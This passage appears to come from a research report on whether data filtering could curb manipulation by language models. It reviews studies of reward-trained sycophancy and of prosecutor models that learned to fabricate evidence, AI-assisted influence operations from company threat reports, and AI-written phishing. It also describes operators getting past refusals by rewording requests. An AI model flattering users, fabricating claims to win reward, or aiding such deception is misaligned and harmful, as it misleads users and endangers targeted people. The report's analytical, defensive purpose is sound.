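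Shapira and colleagues then tested reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question that included a user's mistaken suggestion. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. Training on human preferences can therefore teach a model to flatter, but on most of these questions it would encourage the model to correct the user.

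Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found an even weaker pattern in the preferences themselves. People preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in a third. The difference was often largest where the user was right. For false moral claims, it was 23.4 points in the second dataset and −2.3 in the third, so the preference seems to depend heavily on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge.

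Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges told to emphasise values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with judges told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate of inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

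Ratings also record only how people feel at the time. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which emotional conversations with AI improved their mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. Training on only the immediate reaction would still reward such conversations.

### Rewarding persuasion directly

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, the audiences chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. Some kind of harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons.

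The increases sound larger than they are. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 189%, but only from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, and it fell in the other model's posts. Deception also doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement in the messages. In 925 comparisons between sales pitches that one model wrote before and after training, people chose the later pitch 56% of the time, but the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

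Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found much larger changes. Their models played the prosecutor in criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any other evidence as fabricated. A larger language model played the juror and reported a probability of conviction after each of three arguments. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was simply

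reward = final probability − starting probability

When a juror started at 10%, a model with four billion parameters raised the juror's probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training, and one with eight billion raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by an average of 86 points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. They also became more common in two settings that the models had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

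Logical arguments, fabrication and misrepresentation were all associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Some of the fabrication may have been unintentional. When the researchers asked the models whether their invented claims were in the evidence, the models wrongly answered yes more often as training went on. After the models were taught to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, they still used dishonest or coercive tactics nearly as often.

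Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 614 trials argued without any of the 11 tactics they counted as misaligned, which reduced the use of these tactics by 16% to 45%. Once rewarded for changing the juror's mind, the models quickly went back to using them. Penalizing each tactic worked better and cut their use by more than half, but the models then became only about a quarter more persuasive. Penalties worked best after fine-tuning on examples without these tactics from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

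It isn't clear how well any of this would work on people. One typical line from a trained prosecutor was "I urge you to update your belief", which might sway a language model that has to report a number but sounds like an odd way to press a human juror. The same model also played the juror and counted the tactics. However, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained to persuade one language model also became better at persuading two others, and reinforcement learning produced similar gains in *ToMAP*.

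### What Cicero learned from people and from self-play

Cicero, a program from Meta, seems at first to have learned to negotiate by playing against itself. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often betray each other. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in 40 online games against people.

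The program's language came from a model trained on internet text, which the researchers trained further on 40,408 human games containing almost 13 million messages. It learned strategy partly through self-play, in which copies of the program play one another and learn which positions tend to win. These copies exchanged no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation.

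Even the strategy depended on human examples. In earlier work, self-play alone had produced strategies that failed with human allies, and programs that talked only to one another had developed language that people couldn't understand. Cicero's planning therefore assumed that each player tries to maximise

U = u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

where π is the player's strategy, u(π) is its expected value, and τ is a strategy copied from human games. KL measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. Cicero first chose its moves and then passed them to the language model, which wrote messages to fit.

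Cicero learned which deals were worth having from self-play and how to propose them from human text. A filter combined the two by discarding messages likely to weaken Cicero's position, but no reward changed how the language model wrote. Bakhtin and colleagues also designed Cicero to be largely honest by basing its messages on the moves it planned to make. It could still break a promise, because it recalculated its plans after every message.

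Cicero's success owed little to its conversations with other players. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had copies of Cicero play each other with different levels of communication. The most useful level added only 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), which could be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In about two dozen games with people, Cicero won nearly every time but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. Cicero combined superhuman strategy with fairly ordinary conversation, so it is poor evidence that self-play produces manipulation.

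### What the models had already read

All the models in these experiments had been trained on a great deal of human text, including lies, sales pitches and flattery, before they received any feedback. The experiments show that feedback can produce manipulation without instructions for it in the prompt or the new training data, but not that manipulation can arise in a model that was never trained on examples of it.

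Williams and colleagues' model may have learned little that was new from the ratings. They may just have undone its safety training, much as ten examples were enough to bring back lying in Tang and Khanna's models. If so, the ratings changed the model's disposition to use a skill it had already learned from text.

Small experiments on reasoning give some idea of how much relevant text a model needs before reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems set in stories. They varied the share of pre-training data made up of simple problems from a second type of story, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning. The models failed to learn harder problems of that type when the share was zero or 0.1%, but at 1% they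 succeeded even on the hardest.

If persuasion worked the same way, a filter would have to be very thorough. Under the assumptions used earlier for web text, persuasive text would still make up about 1.8% of the corpus after a filter caught 95% of it. An arithmetic threshold may not apply to persuasion, but the comparison suggests that removing nearly all persuasive text might not be enough. *Echo Chamber* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning can make a minority style of answer dominant, so a rare manipulative habit could also become dominant if it were rewarded.

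Filtering looks more promising here because the text a model trains on first can affect what it later learns from rewards. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) found that adding text that showed habits such as checking one's work enabled a model to improve through reinforcement learning. Removing text that shows the corresponding habits for manipulation might make a model slower to learn to manipulate.

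### Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one

The comparison of filtered and unfiltered models proposed earlier would test this directly if researchers then rewarded both models for winning approval or changing minds. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is the closest work on filtering, though it filtered out discussion of AI rather than persuasion. On one set of questions, the unfiltered model chose misaligned actions 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. This suggests that filtering can change a disposition, but it doesn't show whether later rewards would restore the original one.

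For a fair comparison, both models should get the same number of conversations with the same listeners. The listeners should give ratings without explaining them, because a simulated listener who complained about being guilt-tripped would teach the filtered model what a guilt trip is. The models' ordinary post-training would also have to exclude persuasive examples. A second pair of models, rewarded for something harmless such as clear explanations, would show whether the filtered model was slower to learn from conversation in general.

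The most useful measurement would be how many rated conversations each model needed before it manipulated people at a given rate. If the filtered model needed about as many as the unfiltered one, the text had contributed little. If it needed a thousand times as many, filtering would be very useful, even if the model eventually learned to manipulate people. Researchers should also look for tactics missing from the usual lists, since a model that had never read about manipulation might find unfamiliar ways of doing it.

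The result would probably depend on the tactic. False reassurance and excessive agreement take one reply, use ordinary sentences and can win approval immediately, so both models would probably find them quickly. Commitment escalation wins approval only after several turns, and random variation is unlikely to produce the whole sequence. Williams and colleagues' training also became unstable when they extended it to as many as ten steps. A model that had read about commitment escalation could therefore have a real advantage, at least until training over long conversations improves.

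## Influence operations: which parts are specific knowledge

Written instructions should help most with long procedures that people are unlikely to discover by trial and error, and an influence operation is a long procedure. Its organisers have to choose an audience, invent personas to address it, write and post messages, keep the accounts running and find out whether anyone paid attention. If any part of manipulation is removable knowledge, it is probably the instructions for this kind of work.

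The specific knowledge in an influence operation is unlikely to be in its messages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who generated short comments blaming data centres for rising American electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the comments on X, next to links to genuine news stories. An American worried about her own bill could have written the same comment honestly, because the deception was about who was writing and why.

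OpenAI and Anthropic both define influence operations by this sort of concealment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes them as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind them or what those people intend. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) refers to an intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence people, and adds that operators typically hide the origin, sponsorship or coordination of their activity. Under either definition, a true statement can be part of an influence operation, while a false one that somebody sincerely posts under their own name is not. A filter that reads one document at a time cannot identify who paid for it, so a developer would do better to look for playbooks for running these operations.

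### What a public catalogue contains

DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management) is an open-source catalogue of what influence operators do. Its designers took the idea from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of computer attacks. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) explains that DISARM divides an operation into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. Each phase contains tactics, which are the operator's goals at that stage, and each tactic contains techniques for achieving it. Version 1.6.1 has 16 tactics.

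Anyone can read the catalogue online or download it. The DISARM Project's *Techniques*, a machine-readable copy, uses two short sentences to describe, for example, the technique of organising citizens, paid or unpaid, to spread a state's propaganda. They don't explain how to recruit the citizens, what the citizens should write or how to stop a platform from noticing them. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* calls the catalogue descriptive rather than prescriptive, and says its compilers drew on both hypothetical techniques and ones that operators had already used.

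DISARM is meant for defenders. According to the DISARM Foundation, the European Commission and the French government use it to label the techniques in written reports so that analysts can compare operations. Its section on countermeasures is less developed than its section on attacks. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Online Operations Kill Chain* (2023) is another public model of how operations proceed, and covers cybercrime as well as influence.

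A playbook lists things an operator can do and specifies which of them to do this month, on which platform, with which accounts and on whose orders. The list is general knowledge that defenders have published, discussed and taught to each other. Operators keep the specifics in their own files. Some become public through leaks, court documents and threat reports, but a model's training data probably contains far more of the general knowledge. A filter for playbooks would therefore mostly delete knowledge that is easy to find elsewhere.

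### Six steps and four tests

The table divides an influence operation into six steps and shows whether the knowledge behind each step passes the four tests of separability. These assessments are judgements, because O'Brien and colleagues and other researchers who have removed knowledge from models worked on other subjects.

| Step | Main requirements | In few documents? | Hard to rebuild? | Low retain cost? | Hard to restore? |
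|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an audience | Public facts, data analysis | No | No | No | No |
| Building false identities | General language, accounts, money | No | No | No | No |
| Writing and translating | General language | No | No | No | No |
| Posting and coordinating | Accounts, money, ordinary programming | No | No | No | No |
| Avoiding takedown | Specific procedures | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
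| Measuring results | Public figures, ordinary statistics | No | No | No | No |

Choosing an audience takes facts that a model also needs for other purposes. Anthropic describes a commercial platform that profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, and links it to a technology company in Istanbul. The operators used real census and electoral data to find divisions over race, religion and royalty. A political scientist might use the same data to study those divisions, and a model without knowledge of them would explain Malaysian politics poorly.

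Any model that can invent a character for a novel can invent a false identity, such as a retired teacher with opinions about tariffs. Getting an account that platforms and readers accept is harder, but operators can buy one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" that was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that a Russian operation acquired it from an unrelated supplier.

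Language models are best at writing and translating, and nobody could remove these abilities from a useful model. They also let small groups produce a lot of content. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan argue in *Can AI persuade us?* that scale, speed and coordination may be a bigger danger than the persuasiveness of any single message. If they are right, removing playbooks would not reduce the main danger, because a model can write thousands of articles without knowing anything about propaganda.

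Operators often coordinate the posts with the same software that legitimate businesses use. The Chinese operators who wrote about electricity prices asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. In Kenya, one operator used the same template to praise a government minister and to advertise retail brands.

Avoiding takedown depends most on specific procedures. The electricity campaign's operators had extensively analysed how Facebook works and how it might detect them. Their conclusions would be hard to derive in full from general knowledge, and few ordinary users would notice if a model lacked them. But a model could work out some of the principles. The fake news network in France published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, and it takes no specialist knowledge to see why that looked suspicious. Moderators also need to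 know the methods they are trying to stop, so removing this knowledge would make the model somewhat less useful to them.

Operators mostly measure results by counting views, comments and followers. Much of this work is administrative, and they seem willing to leave it to a chatbot.

### What operators asked models to do

AI companies usually rate the reach of an influence operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One to Category Six. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform, and Category Four means it reached the mainstream media. The table lists seven of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026.

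| Operation | Requests to the model | Source of the plan | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Articles, comments, translations | Instructions from others in the network | Four (low end) | OpenAI |
| Content for Rybar, a Russian network | Posts, translations, help with campaign proposals | Operators, perhaps with the model's help | Three (top end) | OpenAI |
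| Promotion of a fake research institute | Social media posts | Unknown | Three (low end) | OpenAI |
| Russian propaganda on a Central African radio station | Scripts, briefings, staff contracts | Operators, mostly in advance | Four | Anthropic |
| Praise for a Kenyan minister | Batches of 50 posts | Operators, in advance | One | Anthropic |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Software for targeting and fake accounts | Operators, with the model's help | Two | Anthropic |
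| Campaigns by Iranian state institutions | Plans, manuals, personas | Partly the model | Three | Anthropic |

In the clearest example of a model withholding its help, a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi evidently went ahead anyway. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan against Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. OpenAI reports that the user proposed six elements, including negative comments, complaints from fake foreign residents and anger about American tariffs. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, and the report covered five of the six elements.

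The user's unit already had plenty of playbooks, so removing knowledge of influence operations from ChatGPT would have made no more difference than the refusal did. The user mentioned more than 100 tactics and claimed that 300 operators worked in one province. The user also said that teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download and run privately.

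This expertise achieved little against Takaichi. On one YouTube channel that OpenAI linked to the campaign, no video had more than four views a month after the channel opened. The user also recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. The harassment of Chinese dissidents may have been more effective, since the user's reports described some of them posting less or giving up.

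The Iranian cases are better evidence for removing playbooks. Three groups of users working in or for state propaganda institutions had Claude write campaign plans, operating manuals, systems of fake personas and schemes for when to amplify posts. Anthropic thinks this would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. Anthropic does not make clear how much of the expertise came from Claude and how much from the users, who already had a state doctrine to follow and knew what they wanted. Some of the work, such as organisational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral, looks more like ordinary administration than propaganda. A model that had never read about influence operations could still have done a lot of what these users asked for, but probably not all of it as well as Claude did.

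Rybar's main user also asked for help with plans, including translating a list of services for clients, editing a proposal for what seemed to be an election interference team in Africa, and discussing possible campaigns in several countries. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals. A well-written plan may help win a contract even if nobody carries it out.

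OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a more successful Russian operation in Latin America, called Dark Clark. OpenAI placed it in Category Five, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior, though they also used it to create some fake leaked documents. They had set up a fake research centre, and its local employees seem to have written much of what it published. These employees apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

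### Reach depends heavily on who posts

One batch of posts for Rybar is close to a natural experiment. The main user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

The larger account therefore had roughly 700 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views. Follower numbers can explain most of the difference in views, but perhaps not all of it. The wording of the tweets also varied, and X's recommendation system may favour large accounts. Still, no manual for writing tweets seems likely to increase anyone's views that much.

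The radio station in the Central African Republic reached people for a similar reason. It already broadcast daily on FM, and the operators used Claude to fill its schedule. Anthropic found that the operations that used state media had the widest genuine audiences. The French agency produced far more text, but the fake news sites it built from scratch had almost no audience.

But low reach does not prove that the models were useless to the operators. Anthropic disrupted several operations before they could build an audience, and some of them might otherwise have reached more people. An operation can also do harm on a small scale, because a dissident's safety can depend on a single conversation. In one case linked to an Iranian opposition movement, the operators had an AI agent copy the style of a real activist from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and talk to his contacts inside Iran, who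 apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI.

### Whether anyone needed the model to supply the plan

None of these cases clearly shows an operator who needed the model's plan to run a campaign. The Kenyan operator had decided on the messages beforehand. In the Central African case, reused templates and standing instructions suggested that most of the planning had happened offline. A user in Pakistan who worked on the Argentine campaign received written instructions and asked ChatGPT to help carry them out. The Iranian groups and Rybar's main user asked for help with planning, but their requests don't show that they couldn't have planned without it.

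Google Threat Intelligence Group reported similar evidence in May 2026. It found that influence operators were using AI for ordinary tasks such as research, writing and adapting material to local audiences, and that some had become better at building tools for their work. None of these uses had given them a breakthrough capability, and Google had not found the generated content in circulation.

A company that writes these reports can see what people ask its own models, but not what they ask a model running on their own computers, where a careful operator would do the planning. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or novel, so they may overrepresent elaborate operations with professional staff. A novice who asked for a plan and then posted under a few fake names might never appear in a threat report. The evidence that experts don't need the model's plan is therefore much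 better than the evidence that novices don't.

### Four things a developer could remove

Campaign manuals are the most obvious material to remove, but a developer could also remove methods for evading particular platforms, ready-made false narratives, or personal data about likely targets. The table gives estimates of how much each removal would hinder an expert, a novice, and a model running an operation on its own initiative. These estimates are rough because no experiment has measured the effects.

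| Material removed | Expert | Novice | Model acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign manuals | Almost no effect | Small | Small to moderate |
| Evasion methods for particular platforms | Small | Moderate but short-lived | Moderate if it has no web access |
| Ready-made false narratives | Almost no effect | Small | Small |
| Data on named private individuals | Small | Moderate | Moderate if it has no web access |

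**Campaign manuals.** Manuals would be fairly easy to find, because they use distinctive terms and make up a tiny part of the web. A filter like O'Brien and colleagues' could probably remove most of them without making the model noticeably worse at anything unrelated. But removing them would bring little benefit, and none against experts, who have their own manuals. A novice may not know that an operation needs backup accounts or a way to measure results, and some would run worse campaigns without the model's help. But they could read DISARM instead, or ask the model for an advertising plan and leave out the disclosure of who was paying.

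Evasion methods are the best candidate for removal on technical grounds because they are the most specific. Losing them would probably frustrate a novice whose accounts kept disappearing, but an expert can learn by testing, as the electricity campaign's operators planned to do with topics, formats and audiences. Removal would also leave the model's programming ability intact. The operators of the Malaysian platform had Claude build software to manage about a thousand fake accounts, including logic to avoid detection. A model with no knowledge of a platform's defences might have written worse evasion logic, but it could still have written the rest of the software.

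**False narratives** are easy for operators to make up. One man in Bangladesh used Claude to generate at least 300 fabricated news stories and 1,500 headlines, aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that had lost power. Deleting older false stories from the model would not have stopped him. It would also have made the model worse at recognising them when people repeated them, and Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest that models are good at talking people out of believing such stories.

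One kind of specific knowledge is data on named targets. Facts about a private person, such as where she works or which protests she attended, may appear in only a few documents. A model couldn't work them out from general knowledge, and almost nobody needs a chatbot to know them. They resemble the private data on which researchers first tried knowledge removal, and privacy is a good reason to remove them whatever the effect on influence operations. The case for removing facts about public figures is weaker, because voters need them. Removing Takaichi's positions from a model would prevent its misuse in a campaign against her, but would also make it useless to a Japanese voter who wanted to know what they are.

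Removal would give even private people only limited protection. The group that impersonated the activist had collected material from more than 500 social media channels and built its own profiles of people inside Iran. It had more information about its targets than any model is likely to have learned in training. Removal would help more against a novice who knew only the target's name, as long as the model could not search the web.

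An AI acting on its own initiative is the most interesting case because it would have no superior to send it instructions. In most automated operations so far, the AI was not acting on its own initiative. The agent that impersonated the activist could keep working without a person directing each session, but its operators had given it files containing approved sources, banned words and rules for avoiding detection. An agent without such files or web access would have to rely on what it had learned in training.

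Removal would then have some effect, though perhaps not a large one. Roger's argument about monitoring a model's reasoning applies better here than to flattery, because planning a campaign across several platforms takes more explicit reasoning. But an agent would find it hard to run an influence operation without web access, and with access it could download DISARM in a few seconds.

### Pasted instructions, changing platforms and defenders

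Several operators have given a model their own instructions. The electricity campaign's operators uploaded a report on their objectives and strategy. In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operators gave Claude a master document describing their mission against the Muslim Brotherhood and reused it in hundreds of sessions. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and the same should hold for a campaign manual. A novice would first have to find a manual, but could get a reasonable outline from a public catalogue and a few threat reports.

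Platforms also change their rules and detection systems, so a model's knowledge of how to evade them goes out of date. This weakens the case for removal, because some of what a developer deletes would soon have become useless anyway. A developer would also have to look for the latest evasion methods before every training run, since each new model learns from newer text. New methods are hard to filter because few documents describe them, which gives a classifier few examples to learn from.

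The same knowledge helps people who expose influence operations. Anthropic began investigating the Central African case after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. Journalists who do this work have to recognise a fake newsroom, trace a story through a chain of outlets and explain to readers what the operators were doing, and moderators have to do similar work thousands of times. A model that had never read about influence operations would be less useful to both.

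A model without this knowledge might also be worse at refusing. When the operators of the Malaysian platform asked Claude to work on one of their dossiers, it identified the document as material for political defamation and balked at language that evoked a psychological operation. To recognize this, it needed some knowledge of what such documents are for. A developer could keep this knowledge in a separate model that screens requests, and could give vetted defenders an unfiltered model, much as Roger proposes for research on protecting people from persuasion. This would reduce the drawbacks of removal, but a local reporter or volunteer moderator without special access still couldn't use the unfiltered model.

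### Refusals, bans and takedowns

Refusals have their own weaknesses. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after a refusal. The Malaysian platform's operators responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and continuing to build the same platform. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke the security forces into acting against them. The operators then switched to anonymous sources.

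That last refusal still seems worthwhile, since an article without names is less likely to get somebody arrested. It also shows an advantage of refusal over removal. A model can help a reporter check an accusation against a militant and refuse to invent one for someone else. Both tasks require the same knowledge, so removing it would hinder both.

A patient operator can easily get around account bans. The man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes tools that register accounts automatically and services that pool many accounts behind a single connection. But the investigations that lead to bans can uncover much more than the account. OpenAI started with some AI-generated social media posts and found the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. In a sample of 36 articles linked to its experts, 34 were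 copies of work published elsewhere. A tip from OpenAI also led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator.

This is an argument against making commercial models useless for influence operations. If ChatGPT had written bad promotional posts, the institute's operators would presumably have used something else, and OpenAI might never have noticed them. Operators who use a commercial model to edit their plans and status reports reveal a lot to the company that runs it, in return for minor editing help.

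Social media platforms act on the accounts and audiences that operations find hardest to replace. The Chinese user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts in the campaign against Takaichi within the first few days. In October 2026, before the American midterm elections, X announced suspensions of accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). The number of suspended accounts is a poor measure of how many people they had reached. Operators can create new accounts, but these start without followers, and the Rybar tweets suggest how much that matters. Takedowns have less effect on an operation that owns a radio station or can get its articles into a newspaper.

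A clear advantage of removal over refusals and bans is that it still applies after someone downloads the model. No company can ban a user who runs Qwen in a police station, and a user with the weights can train the refusals away. If the developers of open models filtered out evasion methods and campaign manuals, every copy would lack them. This would make little difference to the Chinese police unit, which has its own methods and manuals. It would most affect novices who run a model at home and have no manual, unless they look for one online.

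## Social engineering: which parts are specific knowledge

Social engineering is more likely than political campaigning to involve knowledge worth removing. An influence operation can rely on public facts and fluent writing, but a thief who wants an employee's password also needs to know whom the employee trusts, how to get a message delivered and where to collect the password. Some of this is precise technical or organisational detail, and data filtering has been most successful at removing precise detail.

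### The message, the research and the technical means

The message contains a request and a pretext, an invented situation that makes the request seem reasonable. Research on the target supplies facts for the pretext, such as an employer's name or a current project. This research matters most in spear phishing, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) defines as highly customised phishing that typically includes personal or context-specific details. The technical means include fake websites, ways of delivering messages, disguised phone numbers and stolen login details.

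Language models are best at writing the message, which is also the hardest part of the attack to recognise as criminal. Suppose a dentist's receptionist emails a patient, "Please confirm your appointment on Tuesday at 10", and adds a link. A thief who knows about the appointment can send the same sentence with a different link. Only the sender and the link distinguish the two emails, so a filter that deleted the thief's email for its wording would also delete the receptionist's.

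Refusals have the same difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found that most models declined to write a "phishing email" but usually wrote the same thing when asked for an "email". The paper concludes that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

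### Experiments with phishing emails

Heiding and colleagues also ran an early test of the whole process on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups and counted how many clicked a link.

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Existing spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
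| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a person making corrections | 56% |

For the AI emails, GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile of each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a message based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described somebody else. Each email cost about four cents, while doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes.

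Each group had only about 25 people, so any of the three higher rates could be off by 20 percentage points. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, about research jobs open to students of any subject. So the AI matched a good general message, which is easier than matching an expert who has studied each target.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) made that harder comparison in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, with 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular phishing training. Small open models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote personalised emails using the results of a web search for each employee's email address. A security researcher wrote another 100 by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Other employees received generic emails.

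The personalised emails went only to people with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. The second column of the table corrects for this with averages calculated from the study's results for smaller groups.

| Email | All recipients who clicked | Those with public information who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, from earlier staff training | 4.1% | about 5% |
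| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 3.7% | about 7% |
| Personalised by small open models | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. Among comparable people, it seems to have multiplied the rate by 1.5 to 2, though only about 300 of them received each generic email. The effect is still worrying because each message costs only three cents.

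The researcher's emails did more than twice as well as the models', although both drew on the same kind of public information and used the same invented senders. The researcher was probably better at choosing which detail to mention and building a believable request around it. This is a skill, and filtering out facts about phishing might not affect it. The models in this study had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may already have more of this skill.

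The small models also had trouble producing well-structured emails at first. Czybik and colleagues solved this by fine-tuning one of them on invented profiles and matching emails from GPT-4o. A criminal could presumably do the same to a model whose developer had filtered out phishing emails.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 senior volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on at least one. The study did not compare these emails with ones written by people. In a separate test of six models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least often with requests to write phishing emails. The other four each complied at least 70% of the time when asked in at least one of four styles.

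### How much the research adds

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied how much information GPT-4o received about its target. They asked 180 American workers for details of their jobs and showed each of them eight simulated phishing emails. The least personal emails used only the person's workplace. More personal ones added their name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project.

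With each added level, the odds that a participant would say they would click rose by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled between the lowest level and the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). On a 100-point scale, participants rated the emails only 2.4 points more convincing per level. Participants knew that every email was fake, so the results are more useful for comparing levels than for predicting real clicks.

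Extra detail could also backfire. Participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when a request came through a channel their workplace would not use for it. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the people with the most public information clicked only about half as often as other people who had some public information. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the concrete facts, but people with a large public presence may also be more careful.

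Unlearning can do little about this part of the fraud, because the models in these experiments read the facts on a web page or in the prompt. The models Heiding and colleagues used never refused to do the research either, probably because looking somebody up is an ordinary request.

### Phone calls and week-long conversations

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested voice phishing, or vishing, with a telephone agent built from commercial services. A language model chose the words, and other services handled the call and converted between speech and text. The 240 participants played employees of a fictional company and knew some of its sensitive information. Overall, 52% disclosed it to the agent. The figure was 77% among those given no warning and 33% among those given the strongest warning. People may guard an imaginary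 company's secrets less carefully than their own, but the effect of the warnings is encouraging.

In a larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), 4,100 American adults judged recordings or transcripts of scam calls. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% for a call supposedly from a relative in distress. These figures include people who were unsure, and none of the participants was on a live call. The researchers found little sign of new or superhuman persuasive techniques, and think the main risk from voice agents at present is the low cost of automation. If they are right, removing unusual techniques from a model would leave most of the danger in place.

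In romance-baiting, a fraud that takes weeks, a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text and then leads the victim to a fraudulent investment site. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from these operations, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to do the work. The study found that 87% of the staff in one compound handled the early, conversational stages, and senior specialists took over to extract the money.

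The researchers then had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. 46% of participants (about ten people) did so for the AI, compared with 18% (about four) for the human. The two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so professional criminals might have done better.

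Both partners followed a seven-day agenda based on real fraud playbooks, and the AI's agenda was in its prompt. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use a playbook it is given, but not how much the playbook helped. A third partner, told only to be friendly and ask for the favour at the end, would have shown that. Participants mostly praised the AI for being positive and listening well, qualities that developers train into ordinary assistants.

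### Scripts, kits and internal procedures

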